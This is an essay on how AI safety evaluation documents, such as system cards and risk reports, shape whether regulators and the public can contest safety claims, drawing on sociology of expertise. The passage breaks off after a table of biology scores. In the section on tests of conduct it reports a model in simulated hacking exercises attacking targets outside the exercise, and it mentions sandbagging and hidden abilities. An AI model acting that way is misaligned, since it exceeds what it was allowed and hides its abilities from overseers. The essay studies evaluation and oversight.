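# How technical documentation affects whether regulators and the public can contest AI safety evaluations

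## Safety evaluations, the documents that report them, and what it takes to contest one

In a safety evaluation, a developer or an outside body tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to judge whether it could cause serious harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release and report the results in long technical documents. Governments and the public have to decide how much to trust those results. Whether outsiders can dispute a safety claim and get an answer depends partly on what the documents contain and partly on who has a right to be heard.

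Some evaluations measure an AI model's ability in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and a few examine the AI company's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

### From a score to a release decision

Hacking tests are the simplest example. In a "capture the flag" task, the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and asks the model to find it. The model either returns the right flag or does not, so a program can mark the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute was already using such tasks extensively in 2024, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A set of these tasks yields a percentage score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and its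 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

To act on a percentage score, the developer has to relate it to a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. A Critical model can find such flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards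 even during development.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra was its first to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous flagship. It had also found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing. Two days later, OpenAI began a staged release, starting with a limited set of organisations. The version for general use refuses advanced requests such as writing proof-of-concept attacks. The Indian Express reported these details in *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

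An outsider could dispute any step in that reasoning. ExploitBench concerns known flaws, while the Critical definition concerns unknown ones, so even a perfect score doesn't establish that a model meets the definition. OpenAI had to add other tests, then judge whether a handful of successes amounted to an ability that would work across "many" systems. Deciding whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk also takes judgement. OpenAI reached the cautious conclusion about Astra, but critics have more to dispute when a developer concludes that its model falls below the threshold.

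A low score on a safety evaluation is easier to contest than a high one because it is weaker evidence. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it includes better prompts, software tools, extra attempts and further training. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker could. In an October 2024 review, still on its page of policy updates (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. To check a low score, an outsider would need to know what the testers did as well as what the model scored.

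### The documents a model passes through

The thresholds come from a safety framework, a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which also counts these frameworks among the foundations of the EU's AI Act and of state laws in California and New York. Anyone can read a framework, but the developer writes it and can change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026, and the previous version had revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but commits to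 acknowledging the change publicly. Developers have good reason to revise their frameworks, since nobody can yet specify years ahead which tests will matter, but a challenger may therefore be arguing against a standard that the developer is free to change.

When a developer releases a model, it usually writes and publishes a system card, which some developers call a model card, to report the tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data and on use of the model inside the company, followed by an assessment of the model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities that lists the evaluations under the threshold they relate to. It then covers safeguards and possible routes to harm. NPR found that details of how a developer reached its results can be scant.

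A risk report covers much of the same ground but uses it to judge the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Company specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, while the public receives a version from which Anthropic has redacted material for reasons such as trade secrecy, legal duty, privacy or public safety. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. It must obtain an outside review of the near-complete text in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the conclusions.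 The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance, asks for a review.

Some documents go only to a regulator. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send a confidential safety and security report, known as a Model Report, on each covered model to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. There are some strong arguments for this confidentiality, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED Canada, the Canadian government department for innovation, gives the main ones. Test questions about building weapons could help someone build them, and an account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards shows others how to do it again. Published questions also leak into the training data of later models, which ruins the test. The department still wants maximum transparency by default, with more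 sensitive detail going to trusted bodies such as governments and the full findings going to developers.

The last document is the third-party report, written by an outside organisation that has tested the model or reviewed the developer's tests. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own websites. In other cases the public sees the developer's summary. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic wrote that testing by the nonprofit METR had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. A full report can include details that a summary would probably omit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but got four. Under the voluntary disclosure standard SecureBio was following, 20 or more business days are often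 necessary, NPR reported.

### Contesting, as distinct from seeing and understanding

All these documents offer some transparency, which is the chance to see something. Explainability is an understanding of how a model arrives at its outputs. Contestability, for safety evaluations, is the degree to which someone outside the developer can challenge a safety claim on its evidence and get an answer that could change the outcome. Perry Keller and Archie Drake make a similar distinction in Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) between being able to see an AI system, explain how it works and contest its decisions.

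The idea of contestability comes from work on automated decisions about individuals. The design researcher Kars Alfrink defines it as openness and responsiveness to dispute. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes an example from Amsterdam, where the city uses camera cars to read number plates and find parked cars whose drivers have not paid. After the first deployment, officials realised that some drivers had good reasons for stopping, such as unloading. The city added a human check before each fine and a website where drivers can look at the photographs and object. The photographs provide transparency. An account of how the software reads a plate would provide explainability, but most drivers do not need one. The fine is contestable because drivers can object to it, and an official who accepts the objection can cancel the fine.

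Lawyers have drawn on older procedures for challenging decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, based on due process, the principle that people should get notice and a hearing before an authority acts against them. They studied existing systems, including the American procedure for disputing a credit card charge, and distinguished those that fix the details in advance (who must receive notice, how to complain, how soon an answer is due) from those that declare a right and leave the procedure to be worked out. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that American law already requires notice and a chance to object in many government programmes. Most people who think about contesting AI seem to have this sort of appeal in mind. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on Australia's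 proposed AI ethics framework, found that a majority treated contestation as something that happens after a decision.

A claim that a model poses little risk of catastrophe fits this pattern badly. It is addressed to nobody, so nobody gets notice of it. A person contesting a parking fine also has evidence of her own, since she knows where she stopped and why. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) recalls the British school students who protested in 2020 against grades set by an algorithm, with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me". They too had evidence of their own. People who might suffer from a cyberattack two years from now have no such private knowledge of the model, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Disclosure is also riskier, because publishing a set of working attacks might endanger people, while showing a driver a photograph of her own car does not. A successful challenge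 to a safety claim could also have much wider effects than the cancellation of a single fine, since it could delay or restrict a product that millions of people want to use.

Courts offer limited help. Keller and Drake point out that legal rights and remedies generally concern the effects of a decision on specific people, which makes it hard to sue over a harm spread thinly across a society. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, propose group rights to contest AI systems, chiefly with marginalised communities in mind. Group rights would only partly solve the problem, because a risk to everyone has no obvious group to hold the right.

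### Five conditions

Five conditions together give a usable test of whether someone can contest a safety claim. This is a working list based on the difficulties above. It has no legal force, and someone else might reasonably divide the conditions differently. An Amsterdam driver who has been wrongly fined meets all five.

*Access* means that the challenger can obtain the claim and the evidence for it. It fails when the company keeps this material internal. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that commenters on a US government inquiry named lack of access to documentation, data, code and models as one of the main barriers to accountability.

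*Intelligibility* means that the challenger can understand what she has obtained. One numbered claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging caused by known or context-dependent misalignment" will probably be mitigated. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, and misalignment means that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report has a section of definitions, and specialists may well prefer the precision, but a general reader or a legislator with only an hour to read it is likely to give up.

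*Testability* requires a claim specific enough to be wrong and evidence that allows a check. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold. Its system card gave many numbers. For instance, graders estimated that matching what teams had produced with the model's help would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed it. If no result would have counted as crossing the threshold, critics have nothing to compare the reported result with.

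*Standing* is a recognised right to bring a challenge before a body that must consider it. In the same commentary, Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, and METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Mowshowitz could publish his argument on a blog, but Anthropic's policy, which has a channel for employees who suspect a breach, has none for a reader who thinks the company has misjudged a threshold.

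The last condition is *consequence*, meaning that a good challenge must lead to an answer or a change. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer may see a nearly unredacted risk report and publish its disagreements, which is more than most outsiders get. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, and the policy does not require them to reply. A damning review might well embarrass the company into making a change, but that depends on how much attention the review attracts.

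Regulators and the public meet these conditions to very different degrees. A regulator can receive confidential filings, hire people who understand them and, where the law permits, order a change. It may also need information that nobody should publish. The AI Security Institute notes that working out how a model could lead to harm often takes highly sensitive knowledge of particular attackers and methods. But regulators frequently lack the resources to meet their enforcement targets, as Keller and Drake observe, so civil society organisations can often help them. Members of the public have the published documents but rarely have standing. Independent researchers might still catch an error that an overworked agency missed, provided the evidence reaches them. A confidential filing can therefore let the regulator contest a claim while everyone else has to trust that the regulator has examined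 it. If only a few specialists in companies, evaluation groups and agencies can follow the evidence, the result may be expert closure, in which those specialists settle the question and others lose the ability or the right to reopen it.

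## How specialists come to control a regulatory question

Expert closure can happen without anyone intending it. Sociologists and legal scholars have studied how specialists gained control of questions about nuclear power, missiles and pollution, and they describe several mechanisms that often work together. Most of this work is decades older than AI safety documents, so how well it applies to them needs checking.

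### Closing a group and claiming a problem

The oldest explanation concerns who can become a member. In *Open and Closed Relationships*, Weber (1947) calls a social relationship closed when its rules exclude some people, limit what they can do or set conditions for joining. The conditions might be a qualifying test, a period of probation or a vote of the existing members, and some groups have developed secret languages. Groups open and close as their interests change. Guilds, for example, recruited when they wanted strength in numbers and restricted entry when they wanted to protect a monopoly. Weber put maintaining quality first among the motives for closing, but noted that it often accompanies an interest in prestige and even profit. An examination that keeps incompetent surgeons out of hospitals also keeps surgeons' fees up, and surgeons may not know which motive is stronger.

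Frank Parkin built a theory of class on this idea in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979). He argued that dominant groups protect their advantages by exclusion, mainly through property and professional credentials, and that excluded groups try to take some of those advantages back, for instance by striking. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued the reverse, that a group can exclude others because it already holds a privileged position. Cohen's objection applies to AI because a developer controls the evidence about its model by owning the model, regardless of who counts as a qualified evaluator. Letting more people qualify as evaluators would not by itself give them access to that evidence.

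Professions also compete for problems. Abbott's *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) treats this competition as the determining fact in their history, and *The System of Professions* (1988) explains why some of them win. Beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, but only an occupation with abstract knowledge can redefine a problem so that its own methods fit. Abbott's example, quoted in the blog post *The professions as an object of study* (2008), is medicine, which did this with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Abbott calls a profession's recognised hold on a problem its jurisdiction. Something similar happens in AI regulation when "Should this company be allowed to sell this product?" turns into "Does this model cross the threshold?" The second question may well be more useful, but legislators, who can answer the first, probably can't answer it.

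### Calling a matter science or policy

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists publicly distinguish science from non-science and what they gain by it. He called this boundary-work and found that scientists use it to expand into fields that others claim, to exclude rivals as amateurs or frauds, and to protect themselves from outside control.

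One of his cases is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. George Combe, who thought the shape of the skull revealed a person's character, told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves. His opponents, mostly anatomists, answered that only people with the right training could judge claims about the brain. The opponents won, and Combe failed to get a university chair, while phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts. The anatomists were protecting their reputations and jobs, but they were also right about phrenology. Combe's openness to the public did not make his claims easier to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted him, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

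In another case, from 1982, the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic knowledge, which contributed very little to the leak of military technology. The panel also wrote that this research was essential to American technological progress and hinted that it deserved more money. Gieryn argues that the panel could choose the description that suited each purpose. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith, since science really is both basic and applied.

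Jasanoff (2021) recounts in *Back from the Brink* that American health, safety and environmental laws gave agencies the authority to interpret incomplete evidence with the help of a growing "fifth branch" of scientific advisers. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of those advisers, she found that scientists, officials and interest groups all try to label disputed matters "science" or "policy" because the label helps decide who has the right to interpret the evidence. Suppose that a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses. Whether to treat it as dangerous to people at low doses is partly a question of biology and partly a decision about how cautious to be. If everyone agrees to call the whole matter science, the advisers decide how cautious to be as well as answering the biological question.

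Jasanoff's *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a short account of her work, says that people create the boundary between science and policy as they give advice, so nobody can settle such cases by looking up where it is. Politicians can also move a question away from specialists. Jasanoff notes in *Judgment Under Siege* that George W. Bush preferred to treat stem cell research as a matter of "ethics", where elected leaders have more authority. A threshold for an AI model mixes science and policy as the rat study did, because it combines an estimate of what the model can do with a view about how much danger is acceptable.

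### Sealed results

Once specialists have an answer, others start to use it without asking where it came from. In *Science in Action* (1987), the sociologist Bruno Latour called such an answer a "black box", borrowing the engineers' term for a component that people use knowing only its inputs and outputs. A finding begins as a statement about what one team measured with particular equipment. As other people cite it, they stop mentioning the team, then the equipment, and finally state the finding as a fact. Anyone who doubts it has to trace the citations back to the laboratory, and may eventually need a laboratory of their own. Latour thought that most readers of a technical article either give up or go along with it, and that very few can rework it. But researchers also need black boxes, because a chemist who had to re-derive the theory behind every thermometer would never finish an experiment.

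Harry Collins showed in *Changing Order* (1985) that examining how a result was produced does not always settle whether it is correct. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. This could mean that the waves were not there or that the new detectors were bad. To judge whether a detector was good, the physicists needed to know whether it gave the right result, but the right result was what they were arguing about. Collins called this circular problem the experimenter's regress.

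An independent sign that the equipment works breaks the circle. Collins had earlier studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, where success was obvious because a working laser burns things. Even there, he found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful builder had been in touch with people who already knew how to do it. This suggests that a published method may not be enough for a stranger to repeat a test.

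The philosopher Allan Franklin thought that Collins had made the gravitational wave dispute look more circular than it was. Weber's critics had found an error in his computer program, and he had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings turned out to be hours apart. The critics had also fed artificial pulses into their own detectors to show that they could pick up a signal. Collins answered that this calibration works only if artificial pulses resemble real waves, and a determined opponent could deny that they do. Franklin seems right that scientists can have good grounds for ending such an argument. But a weaker version of Collins's point still holds, because the grounds depend on judgement and an outsider who sees only the verdict cannot assess them.

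In AI testing, a working cyberattack is like the laser, because it either gets in or it doesn't. A low score is more like a silent detector, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to elicit it. Evaluators can try to calibrate their elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether the methods recover it. But they have to assume that a deliberately hidden ability behaves like one that nobody has found yet.

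### Numbers as a defence

Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them and have the power to interfere. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed the costs, and the Corps developed increasingly elaborate ways of calculating both while railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more discretion. In 1853 British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace their judgement of whether a life insurance company was sound.

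Requiring officials to follow a published formula makes it harder for them to favour friends and lets critics check the arithmetic. But somebody still had to decide, for instance, what a day's boating on a new reservoir was worth, and the total then hid that judgment. Porter's argument therefore suggests that a numerical threshold for AI safety may be a real concession to critics, but may also shift the debate from whether a risk is acceptable to whether someone calculated a score correctly.

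### More information than anyone can use

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how openness can keep people out of a decision, as the more familiar method of secrecy does. When American agencies write a regulation, they must consider whatever participants submit, and the law sets almost no limit on the quantity. Other parts of the legal system are much stricter. Appeal courts limit the number of pages in a brief and even the size of the type, so lawyers have to work out what matters before they file. Wagner calls the lack of such limits "filter failure".

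Companies with a great deal at stake send the agency letters, technical studies and follow-up memos, and they can threaten to sue if it overlooks something. Groups that represent the public have to read all this before they know whether it matters. Their costs rise while the issues become harder to explain to donors and journalists, so some of them drop out. The agency then loses the opponents who would have picked out the important points and tested the key facts. It is left with a large volume of material from one side, which can win by wearing everyone else down without persuading them.

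In older theories of capture, companies win over officials with contributions or the promise of a job. Wagner argues that information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when no company is trying to manipulate anyone. She doesn't blame transparency itself. Her remedies include providing advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part and having courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of interests has examined its rule.

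Her argument starts from pollution rules, where the agency has a legal duty to deal with the accumulated material. Nobody has that duty for a system card, so a critic who puts similar effort into reading one may get even less in return.

### Doubt close to the work

People who know more about a technology are not always more confident in it. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) diagrams the pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found when he studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them and had doubts. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had far fewer doubts. Uncertainty was higher again among people who distrusted the programme or preferred a different weapon. Senator Barry Goldwater, for example, favoured bombers and made an issue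 of missile accuracy when he ran for president in 1964.

The curve is schematic and rests on a few cases, so it suggests where to look but doesn't establish a general rule. If it holds more widely, a regulator who relies on a test result may be more certain of it than the people who ran the test. The regulator may also mistake an opponent's doubts for ignorance when the testers privately share some of them.

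### The Windscale inquiry

Several of these mechanisms affected the 1977 public inquiry into Thorp, a plant that British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build at Windscale, in Cumbria, to reprocess used nuclear fuel from Britain and abroad. The government ordered the inquiry, which sat for 100 days under a High Court judge, Sir Roger Parker. Friends of the Earth and other objectors called their own experts and cross-examined the company's witnesses, which is far more than a critic of an AI company can do today. Parker recommended that the plant go ahead without delay, and Parliament agreed.

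Brian Wynne's *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) is the standard study of what went wrong for the objectors. Many of them worried about what the plant would lead to, including a wider trade in plutonium, and about whether the nuclear industry could be trusted over several decades. Parker treated the inquiry as a search for facts, so he broke the objectors' case into separate factual claims and judged most of them wrong. Doubts about the industry's record and character had no obvious place in that scheme, and they looked like emotion or misunderstanding. Wynne calls the inquiry a ritual because it made a political commitment look as though the evidence had required it.

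Wynne took part as an objector, so his account is not neutral. A defender of Parker could say that a judge has to decide on evidence and can't rule on a vague distrust of an industry. Later events favoured the objectors' doubts about whether Britain needed the plant, but they don't settle the argument. Thorp opened in 1994, had a serious internal leak that operators discovered in 2005, and closed in 2018. Of the five conditions, the objectors had standing and a good deal of access, but they lost control of the question before anyone weighed their answers.

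### When exclusion is deserved

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that expertise is real and that people acquire it by spending time among those who already have it, which most of the public has not done. Collins thought that his own field, sociology, had gone too far. Sociologists had shown that experts' conclusions depend partly on judgement and social convention, and some readers took this to mean that everyone's opinion on a technical matter deserved equal weight. Collins and Evans separated contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with those who do. They argued that everyone affected by a decision has a political right to a say in it, but that being affected does not give anyone technical knowledge.

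This argument draws the line in a different place rather than simply defending people with credentials. Collins and Evans took one of their main examples from Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl fallout landed on their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how sheep graze on those fells, and government scientists gave bad advice because they ignored this knowledge. On this view, the farmers deserved a hearing as experts without certificates, but a celebrity with opinions about radiation did not.

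Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans had asked who was competent to answer the question but assumed that the question itself was already settled. The objectors at Windscale had complained that somebody else decided what the question was. Both sides have a point, but about different parts of a safety claim. Virologists should judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but they have no special authority on how much of that help is tolerable in exchange for a useful product.

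### What it cost AIDS activists to become experts

Outsiders can sometimes acquire the expertise they lack. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) follows American AIDS activists who set out in the 1980s to change how researchers tested drugs. Early trials gave some patients a placebo, refused people who were taking other medicines and left many sick people without access to the drug. Some participants had chemists analyse their capsules to find out whether they contained the drug, and others shared pills. Activists, several of them with no scientific training, learned virology and statistics until researchers could not easily dismiss them. They argued that rigid rules were unkind and also made for bad science, because desperate patients would break them and spoil the data.

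Some statisticians already preferred looser trials that resembled ordinary medical practice, so the activists found allies inside the profession. Researchers relaxed the rules on who could enter trials, regulators widened access to experimental drugs, and activists took seats on the committees that planned government trials.

Learning the science took time and confidence, and the AIDS activists who managed it were often educated white men. They grew closer to the researchers and further from other activists. In 1992 a group of the most scientifically minded members left the New York branch of the protest organisation ACT UP to form their own group. Some also became more cautious about approving drugs quickly, after evidence mounted that early treatment with AZT did not prolong lives as they had hoped. In 1994 members of the new group opposed the fast approval of another drug, saquinavir,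 because they wanted a larger trial first, and other activists were furious. They had probably both learned something true and absorbed the habits of the people they once criticised, though it is hard to tell.

The case shows that closure can be reversed, but the activists had an advantage that critics of AI companies lack. Researchers could not run trials without patients, whereas an AI developer can finish its tests without the cooperation of anyone who doubts them. The patients also knew things from experience, such as which rules people would actually obey.

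### AI safety researchers as a body of experts

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the term to AI researchers and attributes their influence partly to their access to top decision-makers and their efforts to shape the terms of a debate early, in its technocratic phases. These same factors could also be reasons to worry that specialists will close the debate to others.

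The fullest study of AI safety specialists is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). It traces the field's central ideas to concern about human extinction and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Those ideas spread through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Members of the community then took jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which, according to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, ensures that they keep a voice in debates about AI. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study also describes a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the large policy influence of a fairly small group. The 2026 paper proposes documentation rules so that outsiders can challenge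 the field's claims. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine rival communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is more inward-looking than other research fields.

Specialists in this field hold positions in which they help write the rules. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on extinction risk, became chair of one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice in October 2024. His appointment alone is weak evidence of closure, because he is among the most accomplished researchers in AI and Collins and Evans would presumably want someone like him involved.

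There are signs that specialists are drawing boundaries around what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple idea that the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but they find that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which reports interviews with experts, describes a marked divide between AI safety and AI ethics. One interviewee said that safety groups "have money and presence", and another that the field does not yet accept studies of human beings as a necessary part of evaluation. If that is right, when a psychologist objects that nobody tested how people use a model, specialists may regard the objection as belonging to another field. The interviews show what some experts believe about their field, but not how often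 specialists have dismissed such an objection.

AI safety researchers' separation from academia was partly deliberate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps losing some of its strengths. Joining a web forum is easier than becoming a journal reviewer, at least for people who have learned the vocabulary.

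### What to look for in AI safety documents

Of these mechanisms, Latour's is probably the easiest to check for in AI safety. Anyone can follow a result from a third-party evaluator's report to the developer's system card, then to a press release or a minister's speech, and note which caveats remain. If he is right, fewer will remain at each step. MacKenzie's account implies that testers will express more doubt than the executives and officials who rely on them. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both admitted to weak elicitation in 2024, which fits this account, but two examples are not much evidence.

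The experimenter's regress will probably arise in disputes over low scores. Critics will say that the testers did not try hard enough, and no result will settle the matter unless both sides agreed beforehand on how much effort is enough. Developers may also look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result. A record of every test a developer discarded, with reasons, would show whether this happens.

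If Porter is right, safety documents should become more numerical as legislators and critics put developers under pressure, especially on the subjects where distrust is greatest. If the numbers multiply simply because better tests arrive, his explanation adds nothing. Abbott's work suggests that a concern will affect release decisions only after someone has turned it into an evaluation, and that concerns that are hard to test will stay in the background. Boundary-work would appear as inconsistency, with a developer calling a threshold a technical finding when outsiders ask for a say in it and a difficult judgement when it turns out to be wrong.

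If Wagner is right, then as documents get longer, detailed replies will come from fewer organisations, mostly those that can pay specialists to read them. It would be good evidence against her account if volunteers regularly found important errors in the longest system cards.

Weber's theory of closure and Collins and Evans's defence of expertise predict different things about which critics get a reply. If closure explains more of the exclusion, developers and regulators will respond based on critics' employers, connections and command of jargon. If exclusion mostly follows real expertise, a stranger with a sound technical objection should get a reply, and the objections that specialists ignore should usually be mistaken.

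## How judgement calls disappear into technical text

An outsider with a sound objection to a safety evaluation still has to find the decision she objects to. Developers make many decisions between running a test and reporting the result, and they tend to describe these decisions in the same tone as measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains its methods at length, so it is a good place to trace such decisions. In it, OpenAI concludes that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology and chemistry.

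Before OpenAI could write that, people had to choose which threat to model, which tasks would represent it, which version of the model to test, how much effort to put into elicitation, how to score the answers and where to set the threshold. Someone then had to decide what the results meant.

### The threat, the tasks and the model

In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices who want to create a known threat, and its Critical threshold mainly concerns help for experts who want to create a new one. OpenAI had to guess where novices would get stuck. It hypothesised that they mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so its four tests for the High threshold all cover laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Someone who thinks novices would more often fail to get hold of materials would want different tests, because these four don't measure that. OpenAI also prioritises biology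 over chemistry, because a biological attack could do more harm, and uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category. A reader who sees a finding about "biological and chemical" capability may not realise that every test on the list is biological.

The Critical threshold concerns the ability to design a dangerous new pathogen, which nobody should attempt as a test. OpenAI instead uses stand-ins, such as predicting how single mutations change the activity of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. It acknowledges that predicting SHP2 activity poses no threat and is a more constrained task than open-ended design. It reasons that a low score may therefore indicate limited ability at open-ended design, which is harder. That reasoning holds if both tasks draw on the same skill, which biologists could dispute.

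In tests of conduct, a small change to the scenario can greatly change the result. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly, so a developer could truthfully report either rate.

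Which version of the model is tested matters because developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators can get round this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks most of that training. OpenAI reported helpful-only results on its tests for the Critical threshold, but its results on the tests for the High threshold came from the ordinary Astra, which refused many of the questions.

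For elicitation, the clearest example is a test in which OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser. They let it run up to 64 helper agents and gave it no hints. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

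### Counting refusals

Suppose that an evaluator gives a model 20 dangerous tasks, and the developer's threshold is 50%. The model solves 6, tries and fails at 6, and refuses the other 8. This same behaviour can produce three different scores, depending on how the evaluator counts the refusals. If refusals count as failures, the score is 6 out of 20, or 30%, which is below the threshold. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the score is 6 out of 12, or 50%, which meets the threshold. If refusals count as successes, the score is 14 out of 20, or 70%, which is well above the threshold.

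Each convention fills in eight missing results with a guess. Counting refusals as failures assumes that the model could have done none of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it could have done all of them. Dropping them assumes that it would have solved them at the same rate as the others, so 4 out of 8. That assumption may also be wrong, because a model presumably refuses the tasks that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. The evaluator could give the eight tasks to a helpful-only version, but this is imperfect too, because the different training can change other abilities. For example, OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35 on the SHP2 test and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

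OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. These are Astra's results on the four tests for the High threshold in biology.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
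| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

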